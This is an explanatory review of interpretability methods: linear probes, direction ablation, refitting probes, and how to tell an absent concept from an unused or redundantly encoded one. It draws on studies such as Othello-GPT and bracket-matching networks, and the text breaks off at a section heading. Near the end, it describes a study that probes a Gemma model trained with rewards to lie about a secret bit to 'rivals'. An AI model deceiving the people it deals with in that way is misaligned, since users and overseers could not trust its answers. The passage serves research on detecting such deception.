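# Telling redundant encoding from absence: how to test whether a neural network has, uses or duplicates a concept

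## What does it mean for a network to have, use or duplicate a concept?

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Developers design the training procedure but not the computations that a network learns, so researchers have to work those out afterwards. In one approach, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls concept-based interpretability, researchers propose concepts that a network might use, then look for parts of the network that correspond to them. A concept here is any property of the input that someone can label, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or how deeply the brackets in a line of code are nested.

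A common way to test whether a network needs a concept is to find a pattern in its internal numbers that tracks the concept, remove the pattern while the network runs, and see whether the output changes. Sometimes there is no measurable change, which is called a null result. This null result has three possible explanations, and the test alone can't distinguish them. The network may never have had the concept, and the pattern tracked it only by an accident of the data. The network may have had the concept without using it. Or it may also hold the concept somewhere else, and that copy was enough to keep the output the same.

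### Activations, probes and ablation

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard picture of a layer. Its attention heads move information from one token position to another, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which later layers read. Leaving normalisation aside, the stream after layer ℓ is

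h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

where h_0 is the vector for the token itself, and a_k and m_k are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add. A layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative, but otherwise everything written stays in the sum. It also follows that if someone deletes a concept from the stream at layer 10, layer 11 is free to write it back.

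A single number in an activation rarely matches a single concept, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in the space of activations. An activation's position along a direction is a weighted sum of all its numbers. Several independent directions span a subspace.

Researchers usually find a direction with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept's label from activations. For example, a researcher might run a few thousand sentences through a model, record the activation just before the verb at some layer, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and fit the probe on part of the set. If the probe beats chance on the held-out sentences, the concept is decodable by that kind of probe. Most probes are linear, which means they compute w·h plus a constant, and the weights w give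 the direction.

Ablation is the deleting half of the experiment. It replaces part of the network's computation with zero, an average or a value from another input. To remove a single direction w of length 1, the researcher subtracts from the activation whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The rest of the network then runs on the edited vector.

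### Four states of a concept

A concept can be absent from a network, present but unused, used and encoded in one place, or used and encoded redundantly. Redundant encoding means that two or more places in the network encode the concept and any one of them would be enough on its own.

A network with two numbers in its activation can show all four. This example extends one from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a study of what deleting a probe's direction does and does not establish. Let the label y be −1 or +1. The activation is either noise, unrelated to y, or the label written twice, (y, y). A final step, the read-out, turns the activation into an answer. It may use neither number and answer from something that has nothing to do with y, or it may use the first number, the second, or whichever survives. In the last case, the answer is the sign of the sum of the two numbers.

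| State of the concept | Activation | Read-out takes | Delete the first number | Delete the second | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | noise | neither | same answer | same answer | same answer |
| Present but unused | (y, y) | neither | same answer | same answer | same answer |
| Used, carried once | (y, y) | the first | answer lost | same answer | answer lost |
| Used, carried once | (y, y) | the second | same answer | answer lost | answer lost |
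| Used, carried redundantly | (y, y) | either | same answer | same answer | answer lost |

If the probe happens to settle on the first number and the researcher deletes only that number, four of the five rows give a null result. No deletion separates the top two rows, but a probe does, because it reads y perfectly from (y, y) and stays at chance on noise. To tell the redundant network from the unused one, the researcher has to delete both numbers in the same run. This is easy with two numbers, but a real model's activation has thousands, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which ones to delete together.

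In the redundant row, the sum is 2y before the edit. Deleting the first number leaves y, which has the same sign, so the answer doesn't change. Deleting both leaves 0, and the network's answer is no better than chance. The single deletion still halves the sum, so a researcher who recorded the size of the sum instead of its sign would have seen the loss. Whether this counts as a null result therefore depends partly on the measurement.

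In the toy's "carried once" rows, a probe can read y from both numbers, but the read-out can work from only one of them, and the state's name counts only the copies that the read-out can work from. The count in "two copies" is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the activation (y, y) always lies on a single diagonal line. A probe that spread its weight evenly would find that diagonal, w = (1, 1)/√2, and deleting it would turn (y, y) into (0, 0), removing both copies at once. They count as two because it is possible to remove either one and leave the other readable.

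Someone who mistakes a redundant concept for an absent one may declare a model free of information that it still holds and uses. Mistaking an unused concept for a used one may lead someone to base a control on an internal state that doesn't affect the output.

Studies often show that a network has a concept without being able to show that it uses it. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 statements to sort into coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Linear probes at layer 18 separated the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.79, compared with 0.50 for chance and 0.54 for a baseline that used only text length. The model's own answers, scored on the same two-way split, reached 0.67. The gap could mean that the model has information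 it fails to use, but it could as easily come from a bias in the model's answers, since it called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. Lee ran no intervention and draws a modest conclusion: "Linear probing establishes accessibility, not use."

### What "needs" can mean

People who say that a network needs a concept may have any of three claims in mind.

People who say that a network uses a concept may mean one of three things. The first is that a particular run depends on the concept, so altering the internal state that carries it on that input changes the output. The second is that the task is impossible without the concept, so performance collapses once every trace of it is removed. The third is only that some behaviour depends on the concept, perhaps one that nobody has tested.

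In the toy network whose read-out takes the first number, deleting that number ruins the answer, so the run depends on it. But the label was still present in the second number, so the experiment has not yet tested how the network does without the label. Jiang makes the same distinction, between a model that is fragile to one coordinate and a model that cannot solve the task once the target itself is unavailable. The redundant network shows the reverse. No run depends on either number alone, but the network cannot report y once y is removed entirely.

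For real tasks, whether a concept is indispensable also depends on the test set. A model can get the verb right in "The man waves" by matching it to the nearest noun. This rule fails on "The man with the children waves", where the nearest noun is plural. A model with no concept of a subject could therefore score well on a test set made up mostly of sentences like the first.

The claim that a network uses a concept for some behaviour, without specifying which, is the hardest to refute. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't help the rat find its way through, but it matters a good deal if the rat is looking for a place to climb out. An experimenter who removed the rat's representation of wall texture and timed its runs through the maze would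 see no effect, and would learn nothing about climbing. Similarly, a null result on a single benchmark doesn't show whether a language model uses a concept in other behaviours.

### Where copies can sit

The toy example keeps both copies inside one activation, but copies can also be at different token positions. In "The man with the children waves at us", the fact that the subject is singular may be available at the token "man" and, after an attention head has copied it, at the position just before the verb. Deleting it before the verb leaves the copy at "man" intact, and an attention head in a later layer can copy it again.

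Copies can also sit in different layers. Sharkey and colleagues cite work suggesting that representations in language models may span several layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A researcher who finds one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may not have found every form in which the model encodes refusal, since the encoding may be spread over several layers and components. Two components can also work in parallel, such as two attention heads that write the same information into the residual stream. One of them may be a backup that contributes little until the other is removed, which makes it easy to overlook.

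A network may produce a second copy of a concept only after the first is deleted. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run the same block of layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing a single concept direction during the second loop left all 42 answers intact, while removing ten directions at the same point left only 6. According to the paper, later loops re-derive the missing content as long as few directions are removed. Removing ten directions is a larger disruption than removing one, whatever they encode, so the contrast supports this explanation only if removing ten random directions does far less harm. Still, the single-direction result alone would have suggested that the model didn't use the concept, and the ten-direction result makes that hard to believe.

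### What philosophers ask of a representation

Machine-learning researchers tend to call any internal state a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter conditions, which correspond fairly well to the four states.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a test for each. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, which a successful probe demonstrates. Second, the system must use that information to perform the task. Third, it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. A concept that is present but unused meets the first criterion and fails the second, whereas an absent concept fails the first.

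Her test of use is an ablation that must lower the information about the property, leave information about other properties roughly unchanged, and make the output worse in the expected way. She borrows an example from a referee, in which a model gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children". If an edit removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the split should move towards 50/50. If the model instead switches to 99% "was", its output may be worse, but the verb still agrees with the subject, so the edit must have affected something else.

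An activation can carry the wrong label, which is different from carrying no label. If y is +1 and the toy's activation is (−1, −1), the activation carries the wrong label, so a network that uses it gives the wrong answer. An activation that is only noise has no label that could be wrong. Harding would test for a wrong label by pushing the activation towards the true label and checking whether the output improves.

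Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this but rejects two parts. Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The running example is a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to mop up spilled milk is not exploiting its information about the streets.

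Harding ties correct representation to success and misrepresentation to failure. One of Yetman's objections is that a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will fail reliably, while one whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine on the highways.

The other objection matters more for interpreting null results. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a state represents a property only for a particular task. Yetman finds this too narrow, since owning a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, not just one route. Yetman's account of what it is to have a representation seems better, but Harding's is a safer guide to what an experiment has shown. Every ablation measures behaviour on a particular task, so a null result can justify a conclusion of disuse only for that task.

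Neither account says how to count copies, and both have difficulty with redundancy. Suppose two token positions each encode the subject's grammatical number, and either one is enough to produce the right output. If we perfectly erase one, the output stays the same, so Harding's definition, strictly read, implies that the system does not use the information there. The same holds for the other position, so both copies count as unused even though the system plainly uses the concept. Harding warns that back-up mechanisms later in the network may cancel the effect of an intervention, and suggests checking its effect on the next layer's predictions instead of the final output. Yetman's wording handles redundancy better, since a copy can play a causal part without being indispensable, as each number in the redundant toy example does when it enters the sum. But Yetman's practical test also involves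 altering the state and seeing whether behaviour changes, and it may not change if a second copy is in place.

Harding has a stricter safeguard for copies of a concept inside a single activation. An ablation must reduce the information about the concept that every plausible probe can extract, not only the probe that supplied the direction. Otherwise the result may be a false negative, because later layers were using a form of the concept that the ablation didn't change. She leaves open which probes are plausible stand-ins for the rest of a network.

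## Can a probe show that a concept is present or absent?

A probe can fail to predict a concept's label from a network's activations even when the network has the concept, because the researcher may have used the wrong kind of probe, the wrong labels or the wrong layer. A successful probe is easier to trust, but it may have detected something other than the concept, or something that the network never uses.

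### Why "no information" is almost never literally true

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another. The mutual information I(T; S) between a label T and a sentence S is the amount by which knowing the sentence reduces our uncertainty about the label. According to a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, no computation on the sentence can increase this amount, so I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S) for any function f. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the theorem to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The two sides are equal if f is one-to-one, which here means that no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case

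I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

Anyone with the activations could in principle recover the sentence and, from it, work out the label. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and a researcher can know this before training a probe. The same equation holds beyond BERT for any network that gives different sentences different activations, even one with random weights.

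So if a person can label a concept by reading the text, the activations almost always contain some information about it. An exception occurs in GPT-style models, where each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the activation at "man" can't carry information about later words beyond what could be guessed from the text so far. But in general, mutual information doesn't help determine whether a network has computed a concept or only passed along the words from which it could be computed.

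Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar problem in cryptography. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, yet someone without the key learns nothing from it. Their measure therefore fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and considers how much the best predictor in that family gains from seeing the activation X when it has to predict the label Y:

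I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor gets an empty input. If V contains every possible function, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. Unlike mutual information, the measure can go up when a network processes its input. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't break the data-processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example.

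The amount of usable information can depend heavily on the probe family. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, a and b, each set to −1 or +1 by an independent coin flip, and the label is their product, y = ab. The linear probe with the lowest loss gives both numbers a weight of zero, so its loss is 1 bit with or without the activation as input, and the usable information is 0 bits. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which reduces the loss to 0, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit.

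A claim of absence therefore has to include which probes failed. "No linear probe at layer 10 beat chance" is testable, whereas "the model has no information about y" is nearly always false. Trying a wider family of probes doesn't show whether the model has the concept either, because a probe found by an unrestricted search can detect almost anything. Ideally, the family would match what the rest of the network can compute, but nobody knows how to specify that. Linear probes are a reasonable first choice because attention heads and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

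### Other ways to miss a concept

Even a probe of the right kind can miss a concept if it is applied to the wrong layer. Jiang trained small four-layer networks to report parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. In the LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, linear probes for parity scored about 0.55, 0.57 and 0.60 after the first three layers (chance is 0.50) and 1.00 after the fourth.

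Too little data can also hide a concept. With 100 test examples and two equally common labels, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is about 0.05, so a probe whose true accuracy is 0.55 may look no better than chance. Rare labels make this worse, because a probe can't learn to recognise a value it has never seen. When Jiang labelled tokens in Python code by how many brackets were open, only 7 of the 16 possible values appeared in 2,000 chunks of code. The probe's settings can hide a concept too. Training usually penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise, but in one layer that Jiang probed, too heavy a penalty lowered the accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418.

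### The right board under the wrong labels

The best-known false negative comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move, using lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The network was not given the board or the rules, but its top choice was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. To test whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty.

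The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, and it was only a little higher, between 26.7% and 28.9%, on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board at all, it didn't do so in a simple linear form. Probes with a hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the same network but changed the labels. Instead of labelling tiles black or white, they labelled them "mine" if they belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with at most 75.0% with the old ones.

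This is the product example again. Let m be +1 for a tile that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then the tile is black when mt is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover the colour from them, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The linear probes could still tell empty tiles from occupied ones, which probably accounts for most of their score. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others would score 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 76%.

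Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses the directions they found. In each of 1,000 test positions, they added a direction to the activations to change one tile from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. An edit based on the hidden-layer probes of Li and colleagues did about as well, at 0.12, so those probes had found a real representation of the board, and Li and colleagues were wrong only about its form. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear board representation as established and builds on it.

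Othello-GPT also shows how much a probe's exact location can matter. A linear probe for whether a tile is empty scored 76.8% just before the attention heads of the first layer and 98.9% just after them. Before those heads run, the activation at a given move contains no information about the earlier moves.

The black/white probes failed because the researchers' categories differed from the network's. This could easily happen with a language model. For example, a probe for whether a statement is true might fail on a network that tracked only whether each statement agreed with the speaker. There's no general way to list the alternative labellings in advance.

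### Features missing from the list

Researchers can also have an algorithm collect directions from the network and then try to name them, rather than choosing a concept first and looking for it. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. The dictionary can lack a feature for a concept that the model has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model could name the boroughs of London when asked, but the dictionary had no features for some of them. The dictionary is trained to rebuild activations accurately overall, and a rarely mentioned borough contributes very little to that accuracy. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent until someone has trained a probe on labelled examples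 of it.

People who name features, or single neurons, usually look at the inputs that activate them most. This method overlooks neurons that respond to a concept's absence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from whatever detects the concept and a positive input from something else that keeps it active by default. In an image classifier, a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters might respond to a setter's snout and be suppressed by a spaniel's. The pictures that activate it most contain no spaniels, so they would not reveal that spaniels suppress it.

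Hesse and colleagues tested how common this is in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch of another image into one corner. In the VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch and 2.68 with a random patch. It fell to 0.94 with a patch from those that activated the channel least. A patch that merely contained nothing that activates the channel would have acted like the random one, so these patches must have suppressed the channel. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the activation was −0.14 with no patch, −0.18 with a random patch and −0.24 with a suppressing one.

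A model can base a decision on the absence of a concept. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign case also showed a coloured patch. They then used a standard method to stop the model from treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The model still classified only 17% of malignant cases correctly when a patch was present, because it treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Training against that as well raised the figure to 43%. These results come from image models, and how common neurons that encode absence are in language models is an open question. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can easily handle these neurons because it can give them negative weights.

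### A failed probe that is worth something

A failed probe is much better evidence of absence if the same probe succeeds on a comparable network where the concept ought to be present. Jiang made this comparison using strings of brackets. A program that checks whether brackets match keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the latest on top. The stacks after "([" and "[(" have the same depth but different top brackets. Jiang trained some four-layer networks to report the type of the top bracket and others to report only the depth, then probed all of them for the top bracket.

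A probe might guess the top bracket without any stack, so Jiang tested only positions where a closing bracket exposes a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier. A probe given only the number of brackets of each kind so far still scored 0.755 at these positions. Jiang therefore built a test set from matched strings, in which neither these counts nor the last four tokens help identify the top bracket. Probes that rely on such information score exactly 0.500 on this set.

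| Trained to predict | Architecture | Probe accuracy after third layer | After fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bracket | Transformer | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Top bracket | Mamba | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| Exact depth | Transformer | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Depth in two classes | Transformer | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Depth in two classes | Mamba | 0.548 | 0.525 |

Mamba is an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention as a transformer does. The last two rows are included because the top bracket has only two possible values while exact depth has eleven, which alone might have affected the result. Probes with a hidden layer found nothing extra in the depth-trained networks. So Jiang had varied the kind of probe, ruled out the obvious shortcuts and shown that the method works when the concept is present. In these small networks, training on depth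 alone seems to leave the top bracket almost unreadable, at least to these two kinds of probe.

The contrast did not hold in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Jiang's first attempt at that size seemed to show a difference between architectures instead, with one run of Pythia (a transformer) scoring near chance and one run of Mamba scoring 0.808. But the two runs also differed in how well they had learned their task. When Jiang probed each model at the point where it first reached a fixed task accuracy, and again at the end of training, all four scores fell between 0.844 and 0.871. The earlier gap had come from comparing models at different stages of training.

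The top bracket was probably readable in all of them because of pretraining. Probes on the two models before any training on brackets already reached 0.859 and 0.844, presumably because ordinary text and code contain plenty of brackets to keep track of. Claims of absence are riskier for pretrained language models than for small networks trained from scratch on one task, because pretraining can teach a model many concepts that a single task probably would not.

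### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can learn a task from its training examples without finding the answer in the activations. The activation at a word nearly always identifies the word. A flexible probe can therefore memorise that "walk" is usually a verb and score well at labelling parts of speech, even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the method to part-of-speech tagging, describes giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become a preposition wherever it occurs, and then relabelling the whole corpus with these tags. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the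 real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. The Othello example favors more powerful probes because they miss fewer concepts, but their successes are less informative, since more of them could reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network encodes. It makes sense to report results for both kinds of probe, along with their control scores.

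*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes this method. It tested a technique that gets labels by prompting a language model, without a separate classifier. The technique scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the method's false assumption that activations contain nothing that helps predict random control labels. Each random tag is tied to a word, and the activations encode the word, so a high control score may partly reflect how clearly the network represents word identity.

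Later work adapts the control to whichever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early an activation comes. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so that position still predicts the label as well as before but nothing else in the activation does. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat this control, by 0.284 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

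Jiang's control for bracket depth is similar. It gives each string another string's complete sequence of labels. Probes trained on these labels scored about 0.24, compared with 1.000 for probes trained on the real labels. A uniform guess among eleven depths would score 0.09, and position in the string accounts for the difference between 0.09 and 0.24.

Probing an untrained network gives a different kind of baseline, because it measures how much a probe can extract from the input and the architecture alone. In the Othello study, always guessing "empty" gives an error of about 47%. After the third layer, linear probes for black and white had an error of 27.6% on the untrained network and 20.4% on the trained one, so nearly three quarters of their improvement over guessing did not depend on what the network had learned. The gap was far wider for probes with a hidden layer, at 26.2% against 1.7%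 after the seventh layer, so only the results from these probes were convincing.

### Detecting a concept that isn't there

Neither of these baselines detects when a probe reads a different concept that is correlated with the intended one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied this problem in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. In one of their datasets, the network's main task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the probed concept is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". Negation words are more common in contradictions, so a probe can predict negation fairly well from a network that has learned to spot contradictions, even if the network does not encode the negation words themselves.

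Kumar and colleagues measure the correlation between the main-task label and the concept label by κ, the share of examples on which the two agree when each is written as −1 or +1. At κ = 0.5 the main-task label doesn't help predict the concept, and at κ = 1 the two labels are identical. If κ is 0.8, a probe that reads only the main-task label gets the concept right 80% of the time. They ran probes on representations from which the concept was missing, and the concept appeared more detectable as they raised the correlation. When they trained a network to hide negation from a probe, the probe's accuracy levelled off at a value that depended on κ instead of falling to 50%. This remaining accuracy doesn't show whether the network still represents negation or only contradiction, the main-task label.

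It might seem that the problem would go away if the concept were clearly present, since the probe would then have no reason to use anything else. Kumar and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Their proof concerns linear probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the dividing line and the nearest example. Four examples are enough to see how it works. Let each activation consist of a task feature and a concept feature, in that order:

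- (1, 1) and (−1, 3), where the concept is present
- (−1, −1) and (1, −3), where it is absent

The sign of the concept feature always gives the right answer, while the sign of the task feature is right only half the time. A probe that uses the concept feature alone has weights (0, 1), and the nearest examples lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. With weights (1, 1)/√2, all four examples lie at a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41. This is the largest possible margin, so a probe trained to maximise the margin will use the task feature as much as the concept feature. The task feature helps only with the two examples nearest the concept-only probe's boundary, but those two limit that probe's margin. Deleting the trained probe's direction would therefore also damage the task feature.

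The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the two features sit in separate coordinates. Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on real text without those assumptions, and found that probes mixed the two features there too.

A researcher can check whether a probe relies on the main-task label by training and testing it only on examples with one value of that label, such as the contradictions. The label is then constant, so a probe that had relied on it drops to chance accuracy. This check works only for correlations that someone has thought of and labelled.

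### Readable sums that play no part in the output

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the network may not use what the probe reads. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a tiny network to show this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. It takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its hidden layer holds i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden layer is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6.

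A probe can read i + j perfectly from this hidden layer, but the network does not compute its output by adding k to the hidden number that holds i + j. Geiger and colleagues test such ideas by replacing a hidden number with its value from another input. Take an input where i + j = 3 and k = 3, so the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), the number that holds i + j is 9. If the network added k to that number, replacing 3 with 9 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output remains 6 because the network's weight on that number is zero.

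The example also shows how a concept the network never uses can appear to have a backup copy. If we delete the number that holds i + j, the hidden layer becomes (0, 6, 3). A new probe can still find i + j perfectly by subtracting k from the total, 6 − 3, and the output hasn't changed. A backup copy would produce the same results. But the network never separates i + j from k when computing its output, so it wasn't using the concept even before the deletion.

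Geiger and colleagues chose their weights by hand, but something similar can happen in trained networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from its first layer about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. Yet interventions on the board directions showed that it wasn't using them to choose its moves. This is plausibly because a move's legality depends on a whole line of tiles taken together, and in a one-layer network only a weighted sum comes between the layer's activation and the output. A four-layer version did use the board, much as the full-sized network does.

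Even the full-sized network doesn't always derive legal moves from the complete board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 tiles right and the earliest layer from which they could read off the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, too early to have been derived from it. Yet when they edited the board directions in end games, the predicted moves followed the edit, with only 0.11 errors per position. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves late in the game.

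## What does it show when deleting one direction changes nothing?

A probe can succeed on a network that never uses what the probe reads, so researchers often follow a successful probe with a deletion. The most common version has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept at one layer and scale its weights to length 1, which gives a direction w.
2. Run the network on new inputs and replace each activation h at that layer with h − (h·w)w.
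3. Let the later layers run on the edited activations.
4. Compare the network's accuracy on its task with its accuracy without the edit.

Jiang reports the result as a relative drop, (clean − ablated)/(clean − chance), which makes tasks with different chance levels comparable. If accuracy on a two-way task falls from 1.00 to 0.75, the relative drop is 0.25/0.50, or 50%.

Researchers usually take a large drop in performance as evidence that the network depends on the concept, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. For example, in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small model that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and visual pattern puzzles by repeatedly refining its internal state. Linear probes could read facts about the solution, such as whether a Sudoku row broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy. Deleting the probes' directions did about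 as much harm as deleting random ones, and Rodrigues and Kang concluded that the probes showed what the model represents but not how it solves the puzzles. Their warning about probe accuracy is fair, but the null result is evidence against the model using those facts only if the deletion removed them.

A large drop shows that the network needs the concept only if the same premise holds. That premise is easy to test with one more probe.

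### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested it on four-layer networks trained on three tasks. These were parity and bracket depth, which appeared in the previous section, and permutation composition. In permutation composition, each token is one of two ways of rearranging three objects, and the network must report the arrangement that results from all the tokens so far. There are six possible arrangements, and the order of the tokens matters. Jiang used five architectures: a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, an LSTM and a GRU, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture four times from different random starting points, which gave 60 networks.

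In each network, Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the edited activations. For parity in Mamba's fourth layer, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, both scored 1.000. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of the 60 networks. The two exceptions were both Mamba networks trained on parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them.

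A probe for a concept with more than two values has several directions, such as ten for the eleven possible bracket depths. A new probe could still decode the concept after all of the first probe's directions were deleted together.

Likewise, in the toy network with the activation (y, y), deleting the first number leaves the label readable from the second, whichever number the read-out uses. So neither a large drop nor a zero drop shows whether the network needs the concept.

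Jiang found that the deletion lowered task accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth, although new probes decoded the depth as well as before. On parity and permutation composition, the main text reports drops of 0 to 4.9%. An appendix reports much larger drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The size of the parity drops is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't affect the refit results.

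Deleting one direction measures how sensitive the network is to losing one linear encoding of the concept. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), projecting out a probe's direction for truth at layer 20 of a language model changed its behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing randomly chosen features changed it on only 0.7%. This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on that direction, but the model may also encode truth in other forms, and it might have relied on those if it had been trained without this one.

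### What a successful refit leaves open

The refit check gives a similar result in a much larger model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. Jayabahu deleted a direction that a probe had found for the bit in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and the model's behaviour stayed the same.

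Jayabahu decided beforehand that the deletion would count as successful only if a new probe scored at most 0.600 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The new probe scored 1.000, so Jayabahu calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

When a new probe trained after the deletion succeeds, it shows only that the concept is still readable. The deletion is therefore not a valid test of whether the model needs the concept. The probe's success also doesn't establish redundancy, that is, that the model had a spare copy of the bit and fell back on it. A new probe also succeeds on the digit-adding network from the previous section, which never used the sum that the probe reads.

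The new probe may also have picked up something that merely coincides with the concept. On trials with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu tested such probes on a version of Gemma trained with rewards to deceive rivals. At the final layer, they scored 0.006 on trials with rivals, meaning they ranked nearly all of them in reverse, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. A refit is therefore more informative if its training examples separate the concept from the things most likely to coincide with it.

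### Directions along which activations barely vary

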